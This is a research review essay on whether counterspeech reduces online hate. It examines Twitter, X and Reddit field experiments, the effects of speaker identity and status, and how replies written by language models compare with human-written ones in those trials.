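Warnings seem to work better when they carry a real threat. *Short of Suspension* (2021) reports a preregistered experiment in which Twitter users were warned that hateful language could get their accounts suspended. They then used less of it, at least in the short term. *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter New Study Finds* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021) reports that the drop reached 15 to 20% when the message was polite and acknowledged the user's right to free expression, but that the effect had faded a month later. The reminder about friends and family in Donnay's experiment also warned of consequences, but offenders already knew who followed them, and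 many may have been confident that those people agreed with them or didn't care.

### What ordinary arguments suggest

Experiments can test only a few messages over a few months, while observational studies of real arguments can cover far more variety. Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025), in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter between 2015 and 2018, a period of bitter argument over refugees. The discussions began under tweets by news organisations, journalists, bloggers and politicians, and contained 1.15 million tweets. The researchers labelled almost 16,000 tweets by hand and used classifiers trained on such labels to rate the rest for hate, type of argument, emotion and references to the writer's own or other groups.

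The effect of tone is hard to measure because people suit their tone to the post they are answering. Suppose two members of the Station Road forum complain about the hostel. One sounds worried and receives a calm disagreement, while the other sounds furious and receives an insult. If the first member's next post is milder than the second's, the calm reply may have helped, or the first member may have been milder all along.

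Researchers try to remove this problem by matching. For each user who received a certain type of reply, they look for a similar user who didn't, and compare what the two wrote next. Lasser and colleagues matched on the language of the first tweet and on characteristics of the user and the discussion, and adjusted statistically for the remaining differences.

Matching can only adjust for what the researchers recorded. A counterspeaker may choose a gentle reply because they remember the offender from an earlier argument or notice a hint of doubt that no classifier picks up. The design also required a second tweet from the offender in the same discussion. The comparison therefore left out anyone whom a reply silenced, so it cannot count that silence as an effect of the reply.

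With these limits in mind, a plain opinion, free of insults and not necessarily backed by facts, was surprisingly followed by less hate and toxicity than any other type of argument. The same pattern appeared within whole discussions and from day to day, but Lasser and colleagues don't claim that the time-series models they used there show cause and effect. They describe the effect on the next tweet as small, but fairly large relative to a baseline in which about 20% of tweets were hateful. The effect typically did not extend to later tweets or days.

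Many of these opinions were probably not counterspeech. The category covers any opinion without insults, including one that agrees with the offender. One published example is a remark that most people don't care which policies the government pursues. The finding may mean that hate subsides when somebody responds in an ordinary tone, whichever side they take.

Facts did worse in these public arguments than in the private dialogues about conspiracy theories. Lasser and colleagues grouped facts with honest questions and the exposure of contradictions in a "constructive" category. Such comments preceded less toxic language but more extreme speech, particularly when organised political groups were active. The researchers suggest that evidence provoked a backlash among people committed to a side. That is plausible, since participants in a private survey have no allies watching them. However, the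 study measures extreme speech by its resemblance to that of either of two organised groups, one far-right and one formed to oppose it, so some of the increase could be people talking more like the group that opposed hate.

Sarcasm preceded less hate within discussions, but humour failed in the Twitter experiment. The two results are hard to compare, because a cutting remark about a politician has little in common with a stock picture of an animal. Lasser and colleagues found that mentions of one's own or another group were often followed by more hate, even when the mention was inclusive. This is in tension with the empathy results, because empathy messages nearly always name the group that was attacked. People rarely write empathic replies unprompted, and the researchers found too few in four years of tweets to test them, so the conflict remains unresolved.

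### Does hostility work?

For a while, there was evidence that rude replies work better than polite ones, which fail. Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2024), in *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits*, studied newcomers to 25 hate communities on Reddit, all of which the site later banned or restricted. They paired each newcomer whose first comment drew a reply with one whose first comment drew none, matching them on account age and on the comment's position in the thread, length and emotional tone. Then they divided the share of newcomers who kept posting after a reply by the share who kept posting without one.

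The ratio averaged 0.88 for hostile counterspeech, meaning that newcomers were about 12% less likely to stay. It was close to 1 for polite counterspeech, which indicates little or no effect. Neither kind detectably affected whether people kept using Reddit as a whole.

The final version of the study, *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), came to a different conclusion about tone. It found that newcomers who used hate speech were less likely to keep posting after counterspeech of any kind, and that toxic replies discouraged them no more than civil ones did. The researchers speculate that those who left were only trying out beliefs that are unacceptable elsewhere. Toxic replies did, however, make offenders more likely to be hostile in the rest of the discussion.

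The earlier finding rested on a weak detector. Human annotators agreed with only 31% of the 2024 model's counterspeech labels. Some of the "hostile counterspeech" may therefore have been regulars insulting a newcomer, which would drive people out of most communities. The researchers reported similar results with a more precise model, but that model was right only half the time. Matching on four features also leaves out a lot, including how hateful the newcomer's comment was.

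Leaving a hate community is different from posting less hate, and may be worse if the person goes somewhere more extreme. Lee, in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*, reports a warning from Keith Burghardt, who worked on the study, that an aggressive reply may push people towards unmoderated forums and entrench their views. Departures can also change the overall level of hate in the community left behind, even if no remaining member behaves differently (a composition effect).

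### How far the evidence agrees

The best-supported finding is that a short public reply that appeals to the target's perspective makes some offenders delete a post. Two randomised experiments have found this effect, though both were run on Twitter before its 2022 change of ownership and involved several of the same researchers. They suggest that sending such a reply to 1,000 offenders would lead to between 36 and 84 extra deletions. That would be a small result for a volunteer's effort, but possibly a worthwhile one for a program that costs almost nothing to run.

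Studies also fairly consistently find that attacking the offender doesn't help. In Lasser and colleagues' data, exclusionary remarks about other groups, which overlapped heavily with insults, were followed by more hate. On Reddit, toxic replies led to more toxicity and didn't make offenders more likely to leave. The evidence on humour is mixed, and disapproval has been tested too little to rank it below empathy. No tone has reliably reduced what offenders post over the following month.

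However, almost all these studies tested a single reply. An offender who hears the same objection from a different person every week might respond differently, and Donnay's team recommended testing repeated messages for this reason.

### Changed belief, obeyed norm or avoided trouble?

The Twitter experimenters recorded only behaviour, so they couldn't tell why offenders deleted their tweets. However, some of their results fit one explanation better than another.

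If the messages had changed many people's beliefs about minorities, those people should have written fewer xenophobic tweets afterwards, but there is only weak evidence that they did. Only 13 of the 418 answers in the 2021–22 experiment were apologetic, and even people who apologise may not change their behaviour. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, invited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to talk privately with a chatbot. Many expressed remorse or a wish to change, but the users' behaviour over the next month did not differ significantly from that of a control group.

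The idea that counterspeech works through norms has more support in theory than in the data. The disapproval message appealed most directly to a norm, and its effect was small and uncertain. But Bicchieri's conditional followers care about what people in their own community expect, and a reply from an anonymous account with no connection to the offender is weak evidence of that. A drop in likes might be stronger evidence, because likes come from people whose opinion the offender may value. Gennaro and colleagues suggest that losing this approval could discourage later posts.

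Results from the neighbourhood network Nextdoor count slightly against that idea. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users in which filtering made offensive content less visible but did not change how people behaved. However, people may never notice that a filter has hidden their comment from others, whereas a visible objection and a lack of likes are hard to overlook.

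Offenders' desire to avoid trouble best explains the effect of the suspension warnings, which threatened a penalty without arguing that hate was wrong. That effect wore off within a month. The same desire could also explain many of the deletions, since deleting a tweet takes a second and gets rid of something that might cause problems later. That would fit a pattern in which offenders remove the post someone complained about and then carry on much as before.

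Researchers could separate these motives by sending the same message publicly to some offenders and privately to others, then asking both groups what they believe about the target and what they think their followers approve of. If only the public message led to deletions, the audience would be the main reason for them.

For the rest of the Station Road forum, the offender's motive for deleting a post may matter less than what remains on the page. If the forum removes replies along with the post, the reply that prompted the deletion disappears too, and Anna never learns that anyone objected.

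## Do machine-written replies work as well as human-written ones?

Automated counterspeech could be worthwhile even if a machine's replies worked slightly less well than a volunteer's, because abuse aimed at a program hurts nobody. A fair comparison would send human-written and machine-written replies to similar offenders and keep everything else the same. None of the field experiments so far has quite done that. Some tested programs that post sentences people wrote in advance, others tested language models that write their own replies, and most compared the replies with no reply at all.

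### A bot that built replies from parts

In *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) describe a bot that monitored two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, for about six months and replied to comments that its detector identified as personal attacks. To make it pass for an ordinary man, they bought an account with a posting history, added a few comments a day on topics such as octopuses and jazz albums, and had the bot wait three to six minutes before replying.

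The bot assembled its replies from prewritten phrases rather than composing text as a language model does. Each reply had a friendly opening and one of three messages. The disapproval message asked the offender to avoid hurtful language. The abstract-norm message praised respect for others or the ability to imagine another point of view, and the empathy message reminded the offender that a real person, who might be fragile, was on the other side of the screen. The researchers say disapproval conveys a descriptive norm, but it is closer to an injunctive one because it tells offenders what other people dislike.

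| Reply | Users | Attacks as a share of comments, 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Abstract norm | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

All three groups improved significantly more than the controls, and the differences between the messages could be due to chance. There are good reasons to doubt the improvement. Taken at face value, it means that one or a few canned sentences cut personal attacks by a fifth to a third for two months, which would be a remarkable success.

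The main problem is timing. The 437 controls came from other subreddits, and the researchers divided each control's comments into "before" and "after" at a random date. For the 454 treated users, they divided the comments just after an attack. Suppose a user typically writes 100 comments every 60 days, and an average of two are attacks, made at random times. If the bot replies to one of these attacks, the "before" period contains that attack plus an average of two others. The user's attack rate then falls from 3% to 2% even if the reply has no effect.

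The controls had also attacked somebody in the preceding 60 days, so this bias affects them too, but less strongly. A control with the same habits would average about 2.3 attacks before the random date and two after it. The real controls' rate didn't fall, so the example doesn't match the data exactly, but it shows that timing alone could produce a drop bigger than any in the table.

The team also kept only users who commented at least as often after the dividing date as before it, which excluded anyone who went quiet after a reply. This could hide a benefit, if the bot prompted the most aggressive users to leave, or a harm, if it annoyed people who had lost their temper only once. Bilewicz and colleagues call the study a quasi-experiment and recommend a fully randomised one. They also report that aggression in r/MensRights fell compared with similar subreddits. This comparison avoids the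 timing problem, but the community might have changed for many other reasons.

The Reddit trial by Hemphill and colleagues comes close to the experiment they recommended. The researchers assigned users at random when the detector first caught them in an insult, so both groups entered the trial just after posting one. The trial found no overall benefit, which suggests that much of the drop Bilewicz and colleagues found came from their study's design. However, the two trials covered different forums. Hemphill and colleagues kept their bot out of men's rights forums because a pilot study had convinced them that it would be unwelcome there.

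### GPT-4 under Polish tweets

The first live test of replies written by a language model took place in Poland, where hostility towards Ukrainian refugees was common on Twitter. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues ran it for just under four weeks in August and September 2023 and reported it in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2024).

A program fetched new Polish tweets on the subject four times a day, and a classifier picked out the hateful ones. The program randomly assigned each hateful tweet to receive a reply or not. It compared each tweet due a reply with 23 articles from trusted sources and passed the three closest matches to OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote an answer of up to 200 characters, often with a link to one of the articles. Each reply cost about five cents, and the account identified itself as a bot.

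A person had to approve every reply before it went out. Reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 GPT-4 replies, almost a third. In 238 of those cases, the classifier had wrongly flagged a harmless tweet, although it had raised no false alarms in earlier tests. Other replies were off topic, badly written or contained invented facts. The results therefore apply to a language model under close supervision. Without it, more than 200 people would have received replies over four weeks calling their harmless tweets hateful.

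The team posted 753 replies and left 729 hateful tweets alone. They measured engagement, defined as new likes divided by new views over the following days. Among tweets that started a thread and gained at least ten new views, engagement fell by a significant 23%, from 3.5 likes per 100 views to 2.7. The other three results were not significant. Engagement fell by 8% among thread-starting tweets with at least 100 new views. Among hateful tweets that were replies, it rose by 8% or fell by 16%, depending on the minimum number of views.

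Even the 23% result is shaky. By the usual test, there would be a 2.7% chance of such a fall if the replies had no effect, but the researchers appear to have tested only for a fall. Testing for a change in either direction would double the figure to 5.4%, just above the 5% threshold. Reviewers also dropped tweets from the treated group when GPT-4 had answered them badly. They couldn't screen the control group this way because its tweets had no replies, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

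Other people also replied more when the bot joined in. For thread-starting tweets with at least ten new views, replies per 1,000 views rose from about three to about eight, excluding the bot's own. Nobody recorded whether these people were supporting the refugees or abusing the bot. The rise was larger when the bot included a link, but links did not reduce likes.

These results don't measure hate. Fewer likes suggest that some readers withheld approval, as readers may have in the experiment by Gennaro's team. But Podolak and colleagues didn't track what the offenders posted next, and they had no human-written replies for comparison.

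### Generic against contextualised replies

A year later, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) made a direct comparison on X (formerly Twitter) in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*. They followed 2,664 users who had posted hateful messages in June and July 2024. Each user received one of four replies or none.

Two of the replies were generic. One appealed to empathy, the other warned that such posts have consequences for their writer, and each had five prewritten versions. The other two made the same appeals but were contextualised, meaning that Meta's language model Llama 3 read the hateful post and wrote a response to it of 30 to 40 words. On the Station Road forum, a generic warning would tell the offender that hate speech can damage a person's reputation, while a contextualised one might point out that neighbours and employers can see who is calling the hostel families thieves.

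All replies came from accounts with unisex English names that gave no hint of politics or nationality. People ran these accounts and checked the replies Llama 3 had written. Two weeks later, the team recorded whether the offender had deleted the post, how many hateful posts they had written since, and how much the average toxicity of their posts had changed. Software counted the hateful posts and scored toxicity, using up to 100 of each user's posts.

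| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts over two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Contextualised empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Contextualised warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjusting for each user's earlier behaviour and account details, Bär and colleagues found that the generic warning reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per user, or about 11%. Neither contextualised reply significantly improved any of the three outcomes. The contextualised empathy reply made offenders 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete the post, compared with no reply.

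In direct comparisons, the contextualised warning was followed by 0.84 more hateful posts than the generic one, and toxicity rose 2.8 points more after contextualised empathy than after generic empathy. The generic version did better in five of the six comparisons the table allows.

People wrote all the generic replies and Llama 3 wrote all the contextualised ones, so this result can't show whether the difference came from the author or the content. The contextualised replies may have failed because a machine wrote them. They may also have failed because a stranger who discusses the details of a post invites an argument about them, in which case contextualised replies written by people would do no better. To separate these explanations, researchers would need two more groups, one receiving contextualised replies written by people and the other generic replies written by a model.

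### Did the machine's replies backfire?

A reply backfires if it does more harm than silence. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* notes that some studies have found counterspeech encouraging more hate. That may have happened here too, depending on how much weight we give a few borderline results.

Bär and colleagues made 18 comparisons in their main analysis. Twelve compared a reply with no reply (four replies on three outcomes), and six compared a contextualised reply with its generic counterpart. Four of the 18 were significant. If none of the replies had any effect, about one would be significant by chance.

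The four findings come from overlapping comparisons. The generic warning group wrote unusually few hateful posts, which made the generic warning look better than no warning and the contextualised warning look worse than the generic one. If that low figure was due to chance, two of the four findings no longer hold. The researchers report no correction for the number of comparisons. Under the strictest common method, a result would need a probability below 0.3% to count as significant, and the smallest here was 2.2%.

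Only one of the four findings, the drop in deletions after contextualised empathy, shows a reply doing worse than silence. If the five groups were about the same size, around 20 people deleted their posts instead of 38. The generic empathy message, which people wrote, reduced deletions by nearly as much (2.6 points, just short of significance). So if the replies did backfire, the appeal to empathy is a more likely cause than the use of a machine to write them.

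Bär and colleagues also looked separately at users who pay for X's premium subscription, with mixed results. Contextualised empathy was followed by significantly more hateful posts and toxicity among subscribers than among other users, which is perhaps the best hint of a real backfire. But the gap between the two kinds of warning was no longer significant once the calculation accounted for possible differences in how subscribers react.

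The experiment also gives little reason to conclude that machine-written replies are useless. The researchers think they probably didn't miss small benefits, because their sample was larger than those of earlier studies, but those studies were small too. Judging by the published figures, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall in hateful posts of about 14% or more.

Real effects may well be smaller. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Fraiberger, 2026) reports on the largest trial of its kind, involving 73,136 users, in which a 20-week campaign of videos by Nigerian celebrities reduced hate content on X by 2.5% to 5.5%. A single reply from a stranger will probably achieve less. Bär and colleagues would have needed about 4,000 users in each group, instead of roughly 530, to detect even a 5% fall.

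Contextualised machine-written replies have not been shown to help. It is accurate to warn operators that these replies may backfire, but there is little evidence of actual harm.

### Why did empathy fail this time?

In both earlier Twitter experiments, appeals to empathy or perspective raised deletions. Bär and colleagues modelled their generic messages on the first experiment, but deletions fell. The margin of error for their generic empathy message ranges from a drop of about five points to roughly no change, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference from the earlier results.

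Bär and colleagues suspect that X had changed. They cite reports that the site had grown more hostile, and suggest that people who face fewer repercussions are harder to persuade. This is plausible, but one figure in their data doesn't fit it well. Among users who received no reply, 7.1% deleted their posts within two weeks, compared with 5.1% over four weeks in the 2021–22 experiment. This gives no clear sign that X users had become less willing to delete hateful posts in general, though they may have become less willing to do so when a stranger asked.

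The experiments also covered different people and posts. The earlier ones focused on racist and xenophobic tweets. In 2024 the search terms ranged from ethnic slurs to words such as "zionist", "jihad" and "redneck", and the researchers excluded replies and anyone who had posted fewer than five times in the previous week. An appeal to imagine the target's feelings may work less well on someone who posts out of political commitment than on someone who has casually used a slur.

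Bär and colleagues suggest that offenders recognised the contextualised replies as machine-written and felt deceived. They didn't ask any offenders, so this is a guess. It also can't explain why the human-written empathy message did just as badly on deletions. The accounts did not disclose that a model was involved, although one review, *Beyond automation* by Cosola, Paciello and colleagues (2026), says in its discussion that the experiment disclosed this and that the disclosure caused the backfire.

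The results for warnings add to the confusion. In the winter of 2020–21, empathy seemed to work and a warning didn't, but the 2024 experiment, which used a generic warning, seemed to show the reverse. An operator who switched from empathy to warnings because of the later result would be relying on evidence no stronger than the evidence for keeping empathy.

### How researchers grade generated replies

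Field experiments are slow and involve strangers who haven't been asked to take part, so most researchers judge a system by the text it writes. Cosola and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of AI-generated counterspeech and named only three that tested it in real settings: the Reddit bot, the Polish experiment and the experiment on X.

The easiest way to evaluate a generated reply is to have software compare it with one that a person wrote, often by counting the words they share. This penalises a good reply that makes a different point. People can also rate replies for qualities such as politeness, relevance and persuasiveness, and researchers increasingly use another language model to do the rating. Cosola and colleagues report that these models' ratings match people's better than word counts do, but that one model often scored machine-written replies above those that people had preferred or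 edited. That bias makes it unsuitable for deciding whether machines write as well as people.

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, used software and human raters to find out what kind of tailoring helps. They had 36 versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, answer the same 128 toxic comments from American political subreddits. Some versions also received the preceding messages in the thread, ten of the offender's earlier comments, or a summary of the offender's style and interests. Others were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on collections of counterspeech or ordinary Reddit conversations.

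The team chose seven versions for human rating: a baseline given only the toxic comment, and the versions that software ranked best and worst within each type of tailoring. Almost 4,800 crowdworkers rated replies from all seven. About half saw only the toxic comment and the reply, and the rest also saw the thread and a description of the offender.

Four of the six tailored versions scored worse than the baseline on nearly every measure, including persuasiveness. The other two did about as well or slightly better. In the group that saw no background, the version with both the thread and the offender's comments scored significantly higher on how likely it was to persuade the offender. In the group that saw the background, only the version with the thread alone did.

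All four poor versions had been fine-tuned, unlike the two good ones. Cima and colleagues could isolate the effect of fine-tuning because two versions received the same information about the thread and the offender, and only one of them was fine-tuned. Every reply from the version without fine-tuning addressed the offender's conduct in some way, such as by asking for respect, while 91% of the fine-tuned version's replies didn't address it at all and about 9% were toxic. The fine-tuned model had learned to write like the people in its training material, some of whom were simply arguing. Context is therefore better supplied in the model's instructions, without fine-tuning.

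The software's rankings were misleading, placing the two versions that people liked best near the bottom and one of those they liked least near the top. The human ratings weren't very reliable either, since raters agreed little about which replies were better.

The raters did agree that the four poor versions seemed more human than the baseline but were less persuasive. They seem to have preferred the formal, recognisable voice of a moderator, even though it sounded like a machine. If offenders share that preference, a machine-like style does not explain why Llama 3's replies failed in the X experiment. But the deeper problem with all such ratings is that the raters are not the offenders.

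### Why a persuasive-looking reply may change nothing

Cima and colleagues' raters had to guess whether a reply would persuade someone else. They were paid to read the whole reply, had not written the toxic comment and had no pride at stake. An offender may skip the reply, resent a stranger's interference, or have meant the comment to hurt. A neutral reader rates a polite, relevant reply highly whether or not it overcomes any of these obstacles.

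The ratings also covered a flattering sample, the 20 replies most typical of each version's output. None of these was toxic, but between 3% and 13% of all replies from the fine-tuned versions were. On a forum, one abusive reply from an official bot might do more harm than many good replies could undo.

Two field experiments suggest that people's impressions of a reply can differ from its effect on behaviour. Before running one of them, Bär and colleagues asked 500 people to assess warnings written by Llama 3 and by humans, and the respondents recognised both as warnings equally often. On X, fewer hateful posts followed the human-written warning than the contextualised, machine-written one, though this difference is fragile and may not be real.

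Foote and colleagues provide clearer evidence from private chats between chatbots and toxic Reddit users. Their first chatbots, which ran on OpenAI's models, asked people why they had written a comment that moderators had removed. Many users found them condescending. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make the bots more casual and have them ask about online behaviour in general. The share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which users reflected on their conduct rose from 12% to 34%.

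The second set of chatbots scored far higher on every rating of conversation quality, but neither set significantly changed how toxic people were over the following month. Part of the improvement may have come from who took part, since only 9% of the people invited to the second round agreed to participate, compared with 20% in the first. Users with a more hostile record were less likely to have a good conversation, so the best conversations may have been with people who least needed the intervention.

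Ratings are still useful before a field test for weeding out replies that raters find irrelevant or rude. A high score is a reason to test a reply, but it doesn't show that the reply works.

### Newer models

No published field experiment appears to have tested public counterspeech by a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest model in the experiments described here is Llama 3, from 2024, and Cima and colleagues' 2026 paper mainly concerns a model from 2023. People are using language models to answer trolls, as Marcus Hutchins did in October 2026, but without a control group, no one can tell whether the replies make anyone behave better.

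Newer models would probably avoid some of the failures, because they follow instructions more reliably than Llama 2 and should write fewer replies that miss the point. Better classifiers might also spare reviewers most of the false alarms seen in the Polish experiment. These improvements would make automated counterspeech cheaper to run and less likely to embarrass its operator.

It is less clear whether machine-written replies would make offenders listen. The conspiracy dialogues worked by giving people a lot of relevant evidence, whereas a public reply has room for two or three sentences. Many hateful posts also contain no factual claim to rebut. When someone on the Station Road forum simply calls the hostel families vermin, even an excellent writer can add little to what a volunteer would say. The offender's reaction may then depend less on the reply's wording than on whose name is on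 it.

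## Does it matter who appears to be speaking?

Suppose the offender on the Station Road forum gets the reply "We don't talk about people like that here." The reply is good evidence of what the regulars accept if it comes from someone who has posted there for ten years, but very weak evidence if it comes from an account that joined yesterday, because the newcomer may not belong to the "we."

Psychologists call the group a person identifies with their in-group, and other groups out-groups. Status may matter as well as membership, since the offender has more to lose by falling out with a popular in-group member. An out-group speaker may just provoke defiance. Baughan, Cross and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shame on Who?* that political arguments online often go badly partly because people respond more punitively to those who don't share their views. But an out-group speaker who belongs to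 the group under attack has the best claim to know whether the words hurt. There are therefore theoretical reasons for choosing several different speakers, and the experiments don't agree on which works best either.

### Greg and Rasheed

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, varied who appeared to be speaking while keeping the message the same. In August and September 2015, he searched Twitter for people who had aimed the n-word at another user. He kept only users whose recent tweets were more offensive than those of three-quarters of a random sample, which in practice meant that at least 3% of their tweets contained a swear word or slur. He then read the profiles himself to select only white men, and dropped minors and friends who seemed to be joking with each other, leaving 242 users.

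About 50 of the offenders received no reply. Each of the others received one from an account that Munger controlled, within 24 hours of the offending tweet. In it, Munger addressed the offender as "man" and reminded him that such language hurts real people. The accounts had cartoon portraits with the same features and smart clothes, but half had a light-skinned portrait and a name such as Greg, and half had a dark-skinned portrait and a name such as Rasheed. Within each half, some accounts had at most ten followers and others had 500 to 550, which Munger had bought. He calls the accounts bots, though he picked the offenders by hand.

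He followed the men for two months and counted how often they used the slur. Only replies from the white accounts with many followers made a significant difference. In the first week, the 50 men who received a reply from one of these accounts used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the men who received no reply. The average difference over the first month was 0.11 a day, and after two months it was no longer significant. Munger estimates that the 50 men used the slur 186 fewer times in the month, or just under four times each. About half of the reduction came in the first week.

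### What 242 users can show

With 50 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Munger's adjustment for each man's earlier slur use lowers that threshold somewhat. But Donnay's team later found that an empathy message reduced xenophobic tweets by only 0.1 standard deviations, and reliably detecting an effect that small would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. The other three kinds of account may therefore have had small effects that the experiment could not detect. The one significant estimate is also probably too high, since only an unusually large difference reaches significance in a small experiment.

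The published results compare each kind of account with no reply, and don't directly test whether the popular white accounts worked better than the others. Users who received replies from the other three kinds of account also used the slur less, but by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. In the experiment's favour, Munger registered his prediction before collecting any data that the popular white accounts would do best, so he didn't single them out after seeing the results.

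I find no such reassurance in the results on anonymity.

The results contradicted Munger's prediction that anonymous users would care less about a rebuke. The reduction appeared only among the 158 men whose profiles showed neither a real name nor their own face. Without those cues, their race must have been partly a guess, which weakens the claim that they were responding to someone of their own race. Munger points to a theory that people rely more on group norms when they are less identifiable as individuals, but he also warns that users choose whether to be anonymous, so those who do may differ from other users in other ways.

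Among the 84 identifiable men, none of the accounts reduced slur use, and slur use rose by 0.28 a day in the first week after a rebuke from a Black account with few followers. The increase could reflect defiance of a low-status outsider, but with about 17 men in each group, one or two angry users could have produced it. About 30% of all the rebuked men replied, and rebuked men were no more likely to reply, or to be abusive, when the account was Black.

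Anonymity mattered again in a later experiment. In *Don't @ Me*, Munger (2020) rebuked people who were being uncivil to political opponents in October 2016, shortly before the American presidential election. Messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one over the first week, though not on the first day. Contrary to his expectation, Republicans and Democrats didn't respond to different kinds of moral appeal. Tailoring a message to a group's supposed values may therefore be less effective than belonging to the group.

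### The same message seven years later

*The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate* (Cypris, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, repeated the Greg and Rasheed experiment between July 2022 and May 2023. The message was the same, and the popular accounts had more than 400 followers. The main change was that the sample included white men who had aimed the slur at someone even if they rarely used offensive language. Cypris planned to include 800 users but had to stop at 481 because Twitter changed hands and then closed the free data service that researchers relied on. The study doesn't appear to have been published in a journal.

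| Account that replied | Munger: highly offensive users | Cypris: typical offender | Cypris: heaviest slur users |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, many followers | Fewer slurs for a month | No clear change | Fewer slurs for one week |
| White, few followers | No clear change | No clear change | Fewer slurs for two weeks |
| Black, many followers | No clear change | Fewer slurs after two and four weeks | No clear change |
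| Black, few followers | No clear change | No clear change | No reduction reported |

The typical offender had used the slur about once in the previous two months, and the heaviest users in the table had used it about eight times. Across the whole sample, only the popular Black accounts made a significant difference. After four weeks, users who received a reply from one averaged 0.9 slurs, compared with 1.4 among those who received none. The count included the original tweet, so an average below one implies that some of those tweets had disappeared.

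The two experiments' results are most alike for the most offensive users. In Cypris's experiment, popular white accounts again reduced slur use in the first week among people as offensive as those in the 2015 sample. Unpopular Black accounts seemed to make highly offensive users worse, and a reanalysis of the 2015 data showed the same pattern. But Cypris chose these comparisons after seeing the data. The results differ on whether an account needs followers. In the later experiment, white accounts with hardly any followers also reduced slur use among the heaviest users, and the effect lasted longer. Cypris suggests that these users, who had few followers themselves, saw an unpopular account as more like them.

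The estimates are too uncertain to show that typical offenders respond to the victim's perspective and committed racists respond only to their own group, which is roughly what Cypris argues. After four weeks, the estimated reduction from a popular Black account was larger for the heaviest users (1.08 slurs) than for typical ones (0.47), though the larger estimate wasn't statistically significant because there were few heavy users. The headline result is also fragile because it is the clearest of 12 comparisons, covering four kinds of account over three periods, and Cypris reports no correction for making that many.

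The results are also less certain because 124 of the 481 accounts were inaccessible by the fourth week (21% to 32%, depending on the group), and the main analysis assumed that their owners had posted no further slurs.

Bystanders may also have reacted to the speaker's apparent race. They posted comments supporting the hate speech in 1.1% of exchanges (about one) when a popular white account replied, 9.2% (about nine) when nobody did, and 13.4% (about twelve) when a popular Black account did. If the pattern is real, the popular Black account, which did best with typical offenders, also drew the most comments supporting the hate speech. No account made bystanders significantly more likely to speak up against the slur.

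### A stranger who invokes religious leaders

A counterspeaker with no standing can try to rely on someone else's. *#No2Sectarianism* (Siegel and Badaan, 2020) tested this in February 2018 on 957 Twitter users who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. About two-thirds of the users were in the Gulf states. The replies came from an invented user called Mohammed Ahmed. One version mentioned no shared identity, and the others appealed to a common Arab or religious identity, with or without an endorsement from elites.

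Only the religious appeal with an endorsement worked consistently. In the last period the researchers measured, which ended a month after the reply, the anti-Shia share of recipients' tweets fell by 12 percentage points relative to the control group. Unlike some of Donnay's results, this fall in share can't be explained by people tweeting less. About 17% of accounts had disappeared by then, but counting them as having posted no more slurs made little difference. This is the most convincing finding about identity on Twitter, because the sample was four times the size of Munger's and the effect appeared in every period.

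The religious appeal had a detectable effect only with the endorsement, and adding an endorsement did not make the appeal to Arab identity more effective. Siegel and Badaan suggest that religious leaders act as "social referents", people others look to when deciding what is acceptable. The speaker was the same throughout, so the experiment shows the influence of the authority a message invokes, not of the person who sends it.

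The effect was not significant among the 183 users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, where sectarian violence was part of daily life. But the estimate for the final period was almost as large there as in the Gulf, so the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

The message without a shared identity had opposite effects depending on whom users followed. On the first day, users who followed relatively few people posting anti-Shia content posted fewer anti-Shia tweets, while those who followed many posted more. The endorsed religious message reduced these tweets in both groups. These are two results among dozens of subgroup comparisons, but they fit the idea that an unsupported rebuke fails where the local norm favours the offender.

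Siegel and Badaan also surveyed 500 adults in Lebanon. Those who read the endorsed religious message rated sectarian tweets less favourably, though the drop in their willingness to share such tweets could have been due to chance. Those who read an appeal to national identity without an endorsement rated the tweets slightly more favourably, so reminding people of what they have in common evidently doesn't help by itself.

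### Who counts as one of us?

The Twitter experimenters could only infer that a speaker had changed what offenders thought their group accepted. In three further experiments, Cypris asked bystanders about norms directly. Participants in Germany read mock social media posts with a hateful comment and a reply, then rated how much the reply reflected their own group's values and how likely other members were to act the same way.

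In the first experiment, 673 students saw someone from their own university or a rival one object to a homophobic comment. They felt no closer to the student from their own university than to the one from the rival. In the second, 505 students saw a fellow student or an anonymous user object to an anti-Czech comment, and they assumed that the anonymous user went to their university too. People seem inclined to count anyone who opposes hate as one of their own, at least when the groups aren't very different. This is encouraging for an unknown counterspeaker, but it meant that neither experiment could test the effect of group membership.

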